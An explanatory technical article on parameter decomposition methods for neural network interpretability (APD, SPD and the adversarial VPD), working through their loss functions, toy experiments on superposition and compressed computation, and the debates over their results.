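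The simplicity loss should ideally be the total rank of the selected components, added up over all their weight matrices. But rank changes in jumps, which gradient descent can't follow. APD uses singular values instead, which are the sizes of the rank-one pieces in a matrix's singular value decomposition. A matrix's rank is the number of its singular values that aren't zero. The loss is

*Σ over selected components, matrices and singular values σ of σᵖ*

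with p at most 1. For p = 0.9, one singular value of 2 costs about 1.87, while two singular values of 1 cost 2, so the loss favours components that concentrate their weight in few directions. To avoid a costly decomposition at every step, APD stores each component as a sum of outer products and penalises their sizes.

The total loss is

*faithfulness + β × minimality + α × simplicity*

where β and α are constants that the researcher chooses. An earlier version had no k and penalised the attributions directly, but it worked less well, for reasons the team did not find.

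The minimality loss removes all the unselected components together, which is the lenient kind of ablation. Braun and colleagues relied on attributions to catch decompositions that would fail the strict test. The made-up piece from the first section, which reads (½, ½) and writes (4, 3), shows how this can work. On (1, 1), it and the filler that cancels it both have attributions of 3.5. If APD selects one component per input, it could equally select the filler, which alone would output (−4, −3). On (0, 1), both have attributions of 1.8, against 1.6 for the second column, so APD would select a wrong piece. The minimality loss would then be high, and training would move the components away from this arrangement.

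In larger networks, the selected components might produce the right output through different computations from the target network's. For some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained the selected components to match some of the target network's hidden activations. They did not want to match all of them, because theory predicts that unused mechanisms add to hidden activations noise that the network later filters out, but they had no principled rule for deciding how many activations to match.

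### The shortest description

The losses come from the minimum description length principle, the idea that the best description of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits. Here the description has to specify which components influence the output on a given input, and by how much.

Suppose there are 1,024 components and each attribution takes 8 bits to record. Listing every attribution takes 8,192 bits per input. If only three components have any influence, listing just those takes 54 bits, because each needs 10 bits to identify it and 8 for its attribution. A decomposition that uses few components on each input therefore has a short description.

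Braun and colleagues treat a rank-two component as a pair of rank-one pieces that share a label. It costs 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 bits, compared with 36 for two separate components. In general, the cost on one input is

*Σ over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank)*

where C is the number of components, α is the number of bits per attribution, and the rank is the total over all weight matrices. The log₂ C part counts active components, which is minimality, and the other part is simplicity.

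This formula also determines when two pieces should count as one mechanism. In the example, merging two rank-one pieces saves 10 bits on an input that needs both and adds 8 on an input that needs only one. Merging is therefore worthwhile if the network needs both on more than 8/18, or about 44%, of the inputs where it needs at least one. How finely APD divides a network depends partly on α, which the researcher chooses. A larger α raises the threshold, until in the limit every component has rank one, while α = 0 merges everything back into the original network.

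The decomposition also depends on the inputs. Filan gave the example of a car, whose steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever it is moving. A method that looks only at when parts are active would have no reason to separate them. Sharkey agreed that the data must include cases that distinguish the mechanisms.

Filan also asked why APD minimises the number of components per input and not the total number. APD penalises using components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another no more than using the same three on both. Sharkey replied that if the network uses the same machinery on both inputs, training should pull the components towards that machinery and so towards each other. This assumes that the network has true mechanisms to find, and Sharkey was undecided about whether it does. The 2026 method VPD adds a penalty that depends on how often the network needs each piece.

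### Features in superposition

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the right decomposition. The first network reconstructs its inputs after compressing them into a narrow layer, like the three-input network in the first section. One version has five inputs and two hidden activations, and the other has 40 inputs and ten hidden activations. Each input has a 5% chance of being on.

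As in the three-input network, the natural pieces are the columns of the weight matrix, and APD found a component for each of them. The cosine similarity between a column and its closest match averaged 0.998 in the smaller network and 0.996 in the larger, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

However, the components' columns were too short, averaging 0.893 of the true length in the smaller network and 0.935 in the larger. The components still added up to the original weights, so the missing part of each column must have ended up in other components.

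Braun and colleagues suspect that this shrinkage comes from a conflict between the minimality and simplicity losses. Because the hidden directions overlap, the target network's output contains some interference, and a component can reproduce it by absorbing small amounts of other columns. They did not test this explanation.

The smaller network was harder to decompose. APD succeeded on it only when it computed attributions from its own components instead of the target network, a change that didn't help elsewhere. Braun and colleagues blame the strong interference between five features represented in two dimensions.

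### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

The second network has 100 inputs. Each is nonzero with a probability of 1%, in which case it lies between −1 and 1. For every input xᵢ, the network should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix first maps the inputs to a vector of 1,000 numbers, giving each input its own direction. A single layer of 50 ReLU neurons takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. The transpose of the fixed matrix then maps the sum to the 100 outputs. Since the vector already contains the xᵢ terms, the neurons seem to need to compute only the 100 ReLU functions.

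A network with 50 neurons could simply compute 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the others. The trained network had a lower error than this solution, and it treated all 100 inputs nearly alike. When one input was 1 and the rest were 0, it gave about 1.6 for that input instead of the correct 2. Each function used several neurons, which also contributed to other functions. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they could not establish that it was the same as the computation in superposition described in theoretical work.

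APD started with 130 components because some can stop being selected for any input during training. For each of the 100 inputs, it learned a component that used the same neurons as the target network, though again with some shrinkage. It also split the layer's output matrix into about 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues later rejected this result because their method, SPD, found a single piece used on every input.

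Braun and colleagues then checked the components by deleting a random half of them, 10,000 times. The output usually changed little when the components for the active inputs were kept, but the error rose sharply when they were deleted. This tests mechanistic faithfulness by removing unneeded components in many combinations, but the test is partial because it always removes them completely. It also showed that some components wrongly did part of a second input's computation, so deleting them could cause a large error on inputs for which they were supposedly irrelevant.

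The choice of k made it hard to avoid such mixing. With k = 1, which matches the average number of active inputs, many batches contain more active inputs than APD can select components, so some components learn two functions. Braun and colleagues chose k = 1.28 to make this rare. In most batches APD could then select more components than there were active inputs, and it divided some functions among several components. Requiring every component to have rank one in each layer almost removed the problem in a two-layer version of the network, since a rank-one component can't fully compute two of these functions.

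### The same task in two layers

The two-layer version has the same inputs and task, but its 50 neurons are divided equally between two successive layers. Braun and colleagues used it to test whether APD can find a mechanism that crosses layers. Starting from 200 components, APD learned ones that combined neurons from both layers and matched the target network's computation for individual inputs. APD made more errors than it did with one layer, and more of its components handled two inputs.

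The simplicity loss also disadvantages mechanisms that span several layers. If two networks do the same computation, one in a single layer and the other across several, the loss may count a higher rank for the second. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that doesn't depend on how a computation is arranged across layers, but they did not have one.

They also hand-built a network that switches four wave-shaped functions on and off, using ten separate neurons for each. APD approximately separated the functions, but small changes in its settings led to very different results, and the published example was the best of many runs.

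### What the 100-function network computes

The second and third experiments count as successes only if the target networks really compute 100 functions. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the one-layer network does not. They first posted the result in June 2025.

The argument starts from the fixed random matrix, W. Its 100 directions are only approximately perpendicular, so each input leaks slightly into the other outputs. The running total therefore delivers WᵀWx to the output instead of x. To reach the target x + ReLU(x), the neurons have to supply

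*ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − WᵀW*

and I is the matrix that leaves x unchanged. With directions in 1,000 dimensions, a typical entry of M outside the diagonal is about 0.03 in size. The task thus has an unintended second part, which is to correct for the leaks.

Bhagat and colleagues removed the running total and trained the 50 neurons directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, so they could vary M. Their baseline was the simple solution that ignores half the functions. Ignoring a function gives an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is on, so ignoring half of them gives an average of 1/12, or 0.083, over all 100. On sparse inputs, the trained neurons beat this baseline with M from the original network, but not with M = 0, where only the 100 functions remained.

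Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the leaks merely help training find a good solution, as Braun and colleagues could argue. They took a network trained with the leaks and continued training it without them, and its error immediately returned to the baseline. In other runs, larger leaks gave a lower error, up to entries of about 0.03. The trained neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 of the 100 directions that M favours most.

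This is strong evidence that the network's advantage comes from the leaks, although Bhagat and colleagues could not fully work out its algorithm. Weights they constructed from M alone also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained weights did.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, got 50 neurons to compute all 100 functions. They removed the running total, so there were no leaks to exploit, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Under squared error, one error of 1 is as bad as four errors of ½. Under the fourth power, the single error is four times as bad as the four smaller ones combined, which favours approximating every function over computing half of them perfectly.

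The resulting network had nearly the same error on all 100 functions. Each input activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to ten to twelve such sets. The network's loss was about 1/26 that of the best solution considered that computes only half the functions. When trained with squared error, the same network still learned 50 functions and ignored the rest.

So 50 neurons can compute 100 such functions, but Braun and colleagues' network probably didn't. APD's components may still describe how that network responds to each input, and the deletion test partly supports this. But finding one component per function no longer confirms that APD recovered the true mechanisms, because nobody knows what they are. The same doubt probably applies to the two-layer network, which has the same task and the same kind of random matrix, though Bhagat and colleagues analysed only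 one layer. This leaves the superposition network as the clearest evidence for APD. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and SPD on their new network, whose main mechanism they have worked out.

Filan was also concerned that each input in these toy tasks needs only one piece, so the tasks test whether a method finds representations more than whether it finds computational steps. Sharkey shared the concern and suggested adding, in the middle of the superposition network, a rotation that every input would pass through. Bushnaq and colleagues later tried a similar network with an identity matrix in the middle, and APD failed to find the right pieces.

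### Obstacles to larger networks

Every component has as many entries as the network has weights, so 130 components take roughly as much memory as 130 copies of the decomposed layers. Ten thousand full-size components for the small, 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD in 2026 would contain 670 billion numbers. If the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights, the memory grows with the square of the network's size. Braun and colleagues expected most mechanisms to have low rank or occupy few layers, in which case most of this storage is wasted.

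Calculating attributions also takes a lot of compute, because APD runs a separate backward pass through the network for every output. That is manageable with 100 outputs, but a language model has an output for each token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands.

Choosing k is also difficult. Sharkey told Filan that the team searched for values that gave the known mechanisms, which is possible only when one already knows the mechanisms. Nor can one simply set k to the average number of active inputs. Those averages were 0.25 and 2 in the superposition networks, but Braun and colleagues used k values of 0.211 and 1. Apollo Research, where the team developed APD, suspected that selecting the top k caused the remaining mixture of mechanisms.

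Filan suggested that the description-length principle should determine k by itself. Sharkey answered that it can do so only after someone chooses how much error to tolerate and how simple the components must be, so some arbitrary choices remain. The loss weights also strongly affected the results. However, Braun and colleagues found that larger toy networks were less sensitive to such settings, and hoped that the trend would continue.

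Finally, gradients can give a poor estimate of a component's importance. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 0. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the first token gets 0.99995. Removing the component that produces the score of 10 would reduce that weight to 0.5. But small changes to a score of 10 hardly affect the weight, so the gradient-based estimate of the drop is only 0.0005, and APD would leave out an essential component.

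Braun and colleagues suggested two remedies. One is to average gradients over many steps between the full network and the ablated one, which would follow such a curve more closely. The other is to learn a mask for each component on each input instead of estimating importance from gradients.

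## Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues published Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) in June 2025, five months after APD. SPD has the same aims as APD, but it learns rank-one pieces of individual weight matrices instead of components as large as the whole network. It also ablates pieces by random amounts and measures how the output changes, whereas APD used gradients to estimate the effect of removing a piece.

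The idea of training on random ablations came from Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper. Until then, the team had used random ablations only to check finished decompositions.

### Smaller pieces

SPD approximates each weight matrix W by a sum of C subcomponents:

*W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ*

Each subcomponent reads from its direction v and writes to its direction u. The researcher can set the number of subcomponents, C, higher than the matrix's rank, which is necessary to capture mechanisms in superposition.

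SPD stores each rank-one subcomponent as two vectors, which takes little memory. In the 100-function network from the previous section, the matrix that feeds the 50 neurons has 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 entries. A subcomponent of that matrix needs only 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 numbers, so 100 subcomponents take about twice as much memory as the matrix, whereas 100 full-size matrices would take 100 times as much.

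SPD also needs no simplicity loss, because every piece already has rank one and lies in a single matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD avoids APD's shrinkage because it lacks this loss. APD's simplicity loss penalised the size of the weights in each component, which conflicted with the requirement that the components add up to the original network.

SPD splits a mechanism into several subcomponents if it has rank higher than one or spans several layers, and someone has to group these subcomponents afterwards. SPD also leaves biases, the constants a layer adds to its output, undivided and always active.

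### Causal importance

SPD gives each subcomponent a causal importance g on each input. If g is 0, ablating the subcomponent by any amount should leave the output unchanged. If g is 1, the subcomponent must be kept in full, and if g is 0.95, one can remove up to 5% of it.

Measuring these values directly would take too many runs of the target model, so SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict them. Its only input is the dot product v·a, where a is the vector of activations entering the matrix. The small network passes this number through a hidden layer, usually of 16 neurons, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. With 16 neurons, each predictor has 49 trainable parameters.

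A single dot product is often enough to predict whether a piece is important. In the three-input network from the first section, one piece of the second matrix reads the hidden direction (1, 0) and writes to the first output. Its dot product is 1 when the first input is on and −0.5 when one of the other inputs is on instead. In the second case the output is negative, and ReLU discards it. The predictor therefore only has to learn that 1 means important and −0.5 means unimportant.

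### Ablation by random amounts

SPD turns the predicted importance into a mask:

*m = g + (1 − g) × r*

where r is a random number drawn evenly from 0 to 1. For g = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

| Importance g | Mask if r = 0 | Mask if r = 0.5 | Mask if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SPD draws a separate r for each subcomponent on each input. Setting every r to 0 would ablate the subcomponents as much as their importances allow, and setting every r to 1 would leave the network intact. A typical draw falls between these extremes and ablates each unimportant subcomponent by a different amount.

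Csordás and colleagues and Cao and colleagues ablate with the learned mask itself, whereas SPD learns an importance for each subcomponent that sets only the lowest value its mask may take. This also makes training steadier than in APD, where a component outside the top k had no effect on the output and so received no correction from the minimality loss. In SPD, a subcomponent with an importance of 0 still gets a positive mask on almost every draw, so gradient descent can correct it if it does harm.

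### Why any combination must be removable

SPD doesn't use the simpler test of removing all the unimportant pieces together, because a made-up piece and a filler can pass it, as in the first section. The lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper is the extreme case. It has one made-up piece for each training input, with an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others, and a filler with an importance of 0 on every input. One can build it without looking inside the target model.

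A very small network shows how random masks expose such a table. Suppose the output is 2x₁ + 3x₂, so the weight matrix is (2, 3), and there are two training inputs, (1, 1) and (2, 1), with outputs 5 and 7. The piece (5, 0) gives the right answer on the first input, and the piece (0, 7) gives it on the second. The filler is (−3, −4). On the input (1, 1), the three pieces contribute 5, 7 and −7, so with random masks r₁ and r₂ on the two supposedly unimportant ones, the output is

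*5 + 7r₁ − 7r₂*

This equals 5 only if r₁ and r₂ are the same. Removing both pieces or keeping both passes the test, but nearly every other combination fails. With independent random masks, the average squared error is 49/6, or about 8.2. SPD could avoid this error by giving all three pieces an importance of 1. But the original matrix has rank one, so a single piece can reproduce it with a third of the total importance. That piece also gives the correct output of 9 on the new input (3, 1), where the two made-up pieces give 15 and 7.

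Braun and colleagues had described a less obvious version, in which each made-up piece is a specialist network for one of the target model's tasks. Such pieces could work even on new inputs while having nothing to do with how the target model performs the tasks. Ablating them in other combinations would therefore reveal the problem, but testing on fresh data would not.

Random ablation also limits how much of the computation the importance predictors can do themselves. If SPD always removed unimportant pieces completely, the predictors could switch on the right made-up piece for each input. Because SPD instead leaves unimportant pieces in by random amounts, the predictors can't rely on switching them off. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore see little danger in using more powerful predictors. With sparse autoencoders, by contrast, a very complex rule for detecting a feature raises doubts about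 whether the network represents that feature.

### The four losses

The first loss is APD's faithfulness loss, averaged over the weights instead of summed.

The second is the stochastic reconstruction loss, which compares the output of the randomly masked network with that of the target model:

*D( f(x, masked weights), f(x, original weights) )*

As before, D can be the squared error or the KL divergence. In principle, one should average over many sets of random masks for each input, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that one set per training step was enough.

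The third loss does the same for one matrix at a time, leaving the others intact. This reduces the noise that masking every matrix at once adds to the training signal. The third loss should hardly change which decomposition is best, because leaving a matrix intact is the same as drawing r = 1 for all its pieces.

The fourth, the importance-minimality loss, adds up the predicted importances:

*Σ over all subcomponents of gᵖ*

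The total is

*faithfulness + β₁ × reconstruction + β₂ × one-matrix reconstruction + β₃ × importance*

where the researcher chooses β₁, β₂, β₃ and p.

The fourth loss penalizes importance, which prevents the method from simply marking every piece as fully important. The reconstruction losses counteract this penalty wherever lowering a piece's importance would make the output worse.

A single subcomponent shows where this settles. Suppose it contributes 1 to the network's only output. With mask m, the error is 1 − m = (1 − g)(1 − r), and its square averages (1 − g)²/3 over all values of r. Leaving out the one-matrix loss and taking β₁ = p = 1, training minimises

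*(1 − g)²/3 + β₃ × g*

The minimum is at g = 1 − 1.5β₃. For β₃ = 0.003, the weight that Bushnaq and colleagues used for their smallest network, g is 0.9955. For β₃ = 0.2 it is 0.7, and from β₃ = 0.67 upwards the importance drops to 0 even though the network's output depends on the subcomponent. If the subcomponent contributes nothing, its importance goes to 0 for any positive β₃.

The same calculation shows that β₃ sets the threshold below which SPD ignores a piece's effect. For β₃ = 0.003, the best importance is 0 for any piece that contributes less than about 0.067. A threshold is necessary in networks with superposition because unused pieces add a little interference to the output.

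In sparse autoencoders, the exponent p in the sparsity penalty has to be at most 1. With p = 2, an active feature of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but two copies of size ½ add only ½ in total, so splitting a feature needlessly would lower the penalty. If SPD splits a necessary subcomponent in half, both halves are still necessary, so each has an importance of about 1 and the penalty doubles. SPD can therefore use p above 1, and most of the published runs used p = 2.

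### Superposition and the identity matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues first returned to the two superposition networks on which APD had found the right directions but made its components too short. They also added a harder version of each, with an identity matrix in the middle. An identity matrix passes its input on unchanged, so these networks compute the same thing as before, but all inputs now share an extra matrix.

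The comparison below is for the columns of the first matrix. A direction match of 1 means the learned piece points the same way as the column, and a size ratio of 1 means it has the same length.

| Network | Direction match, SPD | Size ratio, SPD | Size ratio, APD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.893 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden | 1.000 | 1.010 | 0.935 |
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden, with identity | 1.000 | 0.992 | APD failed |
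| 40 inputs, 10 hidden, with identity | 1.000 | 1.031 | APD failed |

For the five-input networks, SPD started with 20 subcomponents for the first matrix. Five of them learned one column each, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The researchers therefore did not need to know the right number in advance.

SPD split the two-dimensional identity matrix into two rank-one subcomponents and the ten-dimensional one into ten, the fewest that can add up to matrices of rank two and ten. In each case, only the sum of the subcomponents is a mechanism. The individual subcomponents mean little because, for example, many other pairs would add up to the same two-dimensional identity.

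This result is relevant to feature splitting, in which a method replaces one general piece with many narrow ones when it is allowed more pieces. A transcoder, which imitates a layer with a wider network, could describe the identity matrix with a separate rule for each of the five features, or for even finer categories. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that SPD can't gain from such splitting because the extra pieces would no longer add up to the original weights.

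That argument also depends on the random ablations, because a filler can always correct the sum. In the three-input network, the hidden directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Three pieces that each read one of these directions and write it back would handle any single active input with one piece instead of two. They add up to 1.5 times the identity, so they need a filler of −0.5 times the identity. But when the hidden vector is (1, 0), restoring only the filler changes the output from the correct (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), an error that SPD's random masks would expose.

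### One piece or a hundred

SPD and APD disagree about the 100-function network, though they agree about its input matrix, which carries the 100 inputs to the 50 neurons. SPD divided this matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each input, and each used the same neurons as the target model with nearly the same strengths. When Bushnaq and colleagues switched on a single input at 0.75, only its own subcomponent had a high importance. SPD started with 100 subcomponents per matrix in this run, so it could not have found more.

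The output matrix carries the neurons' results back to the running total. APD split it into about 100 pieces, roughly one per input. SPD found 50 subcomponents, and many of them were important even when only one input was active. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret the 50 subcomponents as a single rank-50 piece that makes up the whole matrix, and they attribute APD's result to a poorly chosen k.

This experiment did not test SPD against a mechanism known beforehand, but the losses give some reason to believe its answer. Fifty pieces that are important on every input add about 50 to the importance loss, while one piece per input would add about 1 when one input is on. The loss therefore strongly favored splitting the matrix, and SPD had enough subcomponents to do so. It didn't split the matrix, which suggests that the narrower pieces could not be removed in arbitrary combinations without damaging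 the output. The 100 functions share 50 neurons, so a piece that reads one function's pattern of neurons will usually respond to other functions as well.

In an online discussion of the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, a reader objected that this result gives no insight into the output matrix, which the reader considered the only interesting part of the network. The input matrix is easy to split because the 100 inputs have linearly independent directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The output matrix turns 50 neurons' activations into 100 results, and SPD does not split it. The reader feared that SPD would also fail to split the output matrices in language models, where each MLP block's output matrix has a direct linear path to the final prediction.

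One of the paper's authors replied that if a network uses a matrix as one linear map for everything, a decomposition should show it as one map. He expected networks that compute in superposition to use their output matrices this way, because a separate read-out for each function would add a lot of noise. He had assumed the opposite in an earlier theoretical construction, until Linda Linsefors corrected him. He expected SPD to find many pieces in matrices that are followed by a nonlinear function, such as input matrices.

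Part of this disagreement is about what a decomposition is for. The reader wanted to know which part of the matrix handles each feature, even for a rotation that applies the same operation to all of them. The author saw no reason to divide such a rotation by feature. On that view, the 50-piece answer reflects how the network works, not a failure of SPD.

The author also conceded that Bhagat and colleagues' findings made the 100-function network a weaker testbed than the team had hoped. None of the paper's toy networks required splitting a matrix into more pieces than its larger dimension. The author reported finding many more pieces than that in a matrix from a tiny language model, but described the result as very preliminary.

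### Too little and too much sparsity

The 100-function network also shows how the decomposition depends on β₃, the weight on the importance loss. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the run with several values of β₃ and looked at the importances with only one input on at a time.

When the weight was too low, a single input made many subcomponents of the input matrix important. The output still matched, but the decomposition failed to separate the functions. When the weight was too high, the importances of the correct subcomponents fell far below 1, as in the calculation above, and the reconstruction losses rose. The output matrix then split into about 100 pieces, close to APD's result, though many of them also had small importances for other inputs.

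SPD can therefore split the output matrix into either 50 or 100 pieces. The 50-piece version comes with a good reconstruction and a clean split of the input matrix, while the 100-piece version comes with a bad reconstruction. This favours the 50-piece version if matching the output matters more than using fewer pieces.

For networks whose mechanisms nobody knows, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several checks on β₃:

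- The masked network should perform almost as well as the target model, with no more error than interference from superposition would explain.
- On most inputs, at least some subcomponents should have an importance of 1.
- SPD should recover any mechanisms that researchers already know. They can also plant one, for instance by inserting an identity matrix into a language model and checking whether SPD finds it as a single high-rank piece.

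The published runs used values of the weight β₃ from 0.003 down to 0.000005, though these are not strictly comparable because p also varied. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, SPD is much less sensitive to β₃ than APD is to k. Goodfire's own summary of the work, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, nevertheless describes the remaining sensitivity to such settings as non-trivial.

### Mechanisms across layers

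In the two-layer version of the 100-function network, SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix. It again found one subcomponent for each input in each of the two input matrices. The two subcomponents for the same input form a mechanism that spans both layers. The output matrices contained 50 subcomponents in total, all important on every input, so the researchers treated them as one piece spanning both layers. The learned pieces tended to give neurons slightly too much influence, and the researchers did not understand why.

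Bushnaq and colleagues then built a three-layer version, with 102 inputs and 17 neurons in each layer. APD struggled with more than two layers, but SPD started from 500 subcomponents per matrix and found the expected pattern, with 102 mechanisms across the input matrices and one piece of rank 51 across the output matrices. These results are less certain than those for superposition, because SPD's outcome depended on the random starting point in both the two-layer and three-layer networks. The doubt about what such networks compute also applies here.

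### Grouping and scale

SPD doesn't group subcomponents into mechanisms. In the toy networks, the researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together because they knew what mechanisms to expect. For other networks, they proposed using APD's description-length principle to merge subcomponents that the network usually needs at the same time. They had no working procedure for this in 2025, but added one in the 2026 paper.

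The 2026 paper describes another drawback of grouping the pieces after training. If a mechanism consists of two rank-one pieces whose effects cancel on inputs that don't need it, halving the whole mechanism does no harm on those inputs. But SPD gives each piece its own random mask, perhaps 0.2 for one and 0.9 for the other, so the effects no longer cancel. Both pieces then count as important on inputs where the mechanism as a whole is not. Nobody knows how often this happens in practice.

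The small predictors may also mark too many subcomponents as important. Each predictor receives only its own subcomponent's dot product, but whether that subcomponent matters can depend on the rest of the network. If a later layer uses a result on some inputs and discards it on others, the correct importance can be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, even when the dot product is the same. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested giving the predictors information from the whole network.

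The importance loss also favours mechanisms that sit in one layer, as APD's simplicity loss did. A computation that uses one subcomponent in each of three matrices adds three times as much to the loss as one that fits into a single matrix, even if they do the same thing.

The largest network in the 2025 paper had about 100,000 weights to decompose. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) later extended SPD to transformers, but random ablation is a weaker test in larger networks. If an output fails exactly when ten particular unimportant pieces all have masks above 0.9, a random draw finds the failure once in ten billion tries. Training on random masks can miss such damaging combinations. According to the 2026 paper, no application of SPD had measured how well a decomposition holds up when someone searches for them.

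## Adversarial Parameter Decomposition

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published Adversarial Parameter Decomposition and used it to decompose a small language model. They abbreviate it VPD, from "adVersarial", because APD already stood for their first method. VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, causal importances and random masks. Its main additions are an optimiser that searches for the most damaging ablations during training and a penalty that discourages subcomponents from combining unrelated functions.

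Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Demand it serves | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst masks the optimiser finds | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | High causal importances | Minimality | 0.0002 |
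| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that the network needs often | Simplicity | 0.0001 |
| Residual penalty | Whatever the subcomponents leave out of the weights | Parameter faithfulness | 10,000,000 |

The loss coefficients differ so much because the losses have very different scales. For example, the importance loss adds up thousands of numbers for each token, while the residual penalty averages tiny squared differences over 28 million weights.

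### Why random ablation was too weak

When Bushnaq and colleagues tried to decompose language models with random masks alone, they found several faults that had not appeared in the toy networks. They concluded that they had underestimated the importance of the worst case. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the output to be preserved under every permitted set of masks, but random masks measure only the average error. In practice this average is never exactly zero, so even a small average can hide combinations of masks that produce very large errors.

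Suppose that 100 subcomponents count as unimportant on some input. Half of them raise the output by 0.1 each and half lower it by 0.1 each, so they cancel. Random masks remove a random share of each one, which typically produces an error of about 0.3. But if the masks remove every subcomponent that raises the output and keep every one that lowers it, the error is 5. The squared error is then 25, which is 300 times the average under random masks. Random sampling would almost never produce this combination, since even the chance that all 100 masks fall on the correct side of 0.5 is less than one in 10^30.

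Language model decompositions trained without an adversary did have such weaknesses. Bushnaq and colleagues found masks that made the reconstruction worse than random while ablating only supposedly unimportant subcomponents.

### Searching for the worst masks

VPD computes masks with SPD's formula, *m = g + (1 − g) × r*, where g is the importance and Bushnaq and colleagues now call r the source. For the stochastic loss, VPD draws r at random as before. For the adversarial loss, it looks for the sources that maximise the reconstruction loss:

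*max over r of D( f(x, original weights), f(x, masked weights) )*

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so VPD approximates it with projected gradient ascent. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the masked network and compute the reconstruction loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every source.
3. Move each source in the direction that raises the loss.
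4. Set any source below 0 to 0 and any source above 1 to 1.

The last step, called clamping, keeps every mask between g and 1.

The small lookup table from the previous section shows the search at work. On the input (1, 1), the correct output is 5, and the masked network gives 5 + 7r₁ − 7r₂. The squared error is 49(r₁ − r₂)². Suppose the sources start at 0.6 and 0.5, and each update adds 0.02 times the gradient:

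| Update | r₁ | r₂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 1 (clamped from 1.76) | 0 (clamped from −0.66) | 49 |

Two updates are enough to find the worst case. Its squared error is six times the average under random masks, which is 8.2. VPD then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the error under the masks the search found.

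VPD also keeps the stochastic loss. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, this loss mainly prevents training from stalling early on, and it also keeps training from improving the worst case at the expense of the average. In both reconstruction losses, VPD draws a number from 1 to 24 for each token and masks that many of the 24 matrices being decomposed, chosen at random. This replaces SPD's separate loss for one matrix at a time, which required an extra run of the network for every matrix.

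### Interference from unused circuits

A perfect search for the worst masks would also reject decompositions that seem good. A network in superposition can contain more circuits than neurons, and the circuits it isn't using on an input still add a little interference to the output. These contributions largely cancel because they are unrelated to each other.

An unrestricted optimiser could ablate every unused circuit whose interference is negative and keep every one whose interference is positive. The remaining interference would then add up and change the output. Under the strict demand, all these circuits would count as important, even though the network barely uses them.

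The arithmetic is the same as in the example with 100 subcomponents, where choosing by sign produced an error of 5, but the two cases differ when the same masks are applied to other inputs. If the defect is systematic, the same 50 subcomponents raise the output on every input, so the masks always cause an error of 5. Interference changes sign between inputs. If the signs on a second input are unrelated to those on the first, masks fitted to the first typically cause an error of about 0.5 on the second.

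Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restrict the search so that it cannot easily fit the masks to individual inputs. Ideally, they would use a single set of sources for the whole dataset, but that would take too much computation during training. They use one approximation for training and another for evaluation.

### Persistent sources and fresh sources

In training, VPD keeps a separate source for every subcomponent at every token position in the batch. A batch contains 64 sequences of 512 tokens, and the decomposition starts with 38,912 subcomponents, so there are about 1.3 billion sources. These sources persist from one batch to the next, so the sources for the tenth token of the third sequence, for example, apply to a different text in every batch.

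VPD updates the sources three times per batch, with a learning rate of 0.01. With the optimiser it uses, each update moves a source by roughly 0.01, so a source needs about 30 batches to travel from 0 to 1. The source therefore can't adapt much to any single text, and it drifts towards values that do damage on many texts in a row. Keeping the sources between batches also saves computation, because the search continues from where it stopped. Methods that train image classifiers to resist manipulated inputs use similar shortcuts.

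Bushnaq and colleagues describe this scheme as efficient but unprincipled. The decomposition adapts to the sources as they adapt to it, so the sources could get stuck at values where no small change would do more damage. The adversarial loss would then be low even though other masks would do much more damage.

For evaluation, they therefore start a new search on every batch, with one source per subcomponent shared across the batch, and use more updates than in training. As a rule of thumb, the number of updates times the learning rate should be about 2, for example 20 updates at a rate of 0.1. They regard the resulting loss as the most important measure of a decomposition's quality. For their main decomposition it was 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the persistent sources at the end of training, and it grew rapidly with longer searches.

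### The run without an adversary

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the effect of the adversarial loss by repeating the decomposition without it and leaving the rest of the training configuration unchanged. They measured how well each decomposition predicted text at different values of the sources. The version trained with the adversarial loss did much better at small values, where the masks remove most of each unimportant subcomponent.

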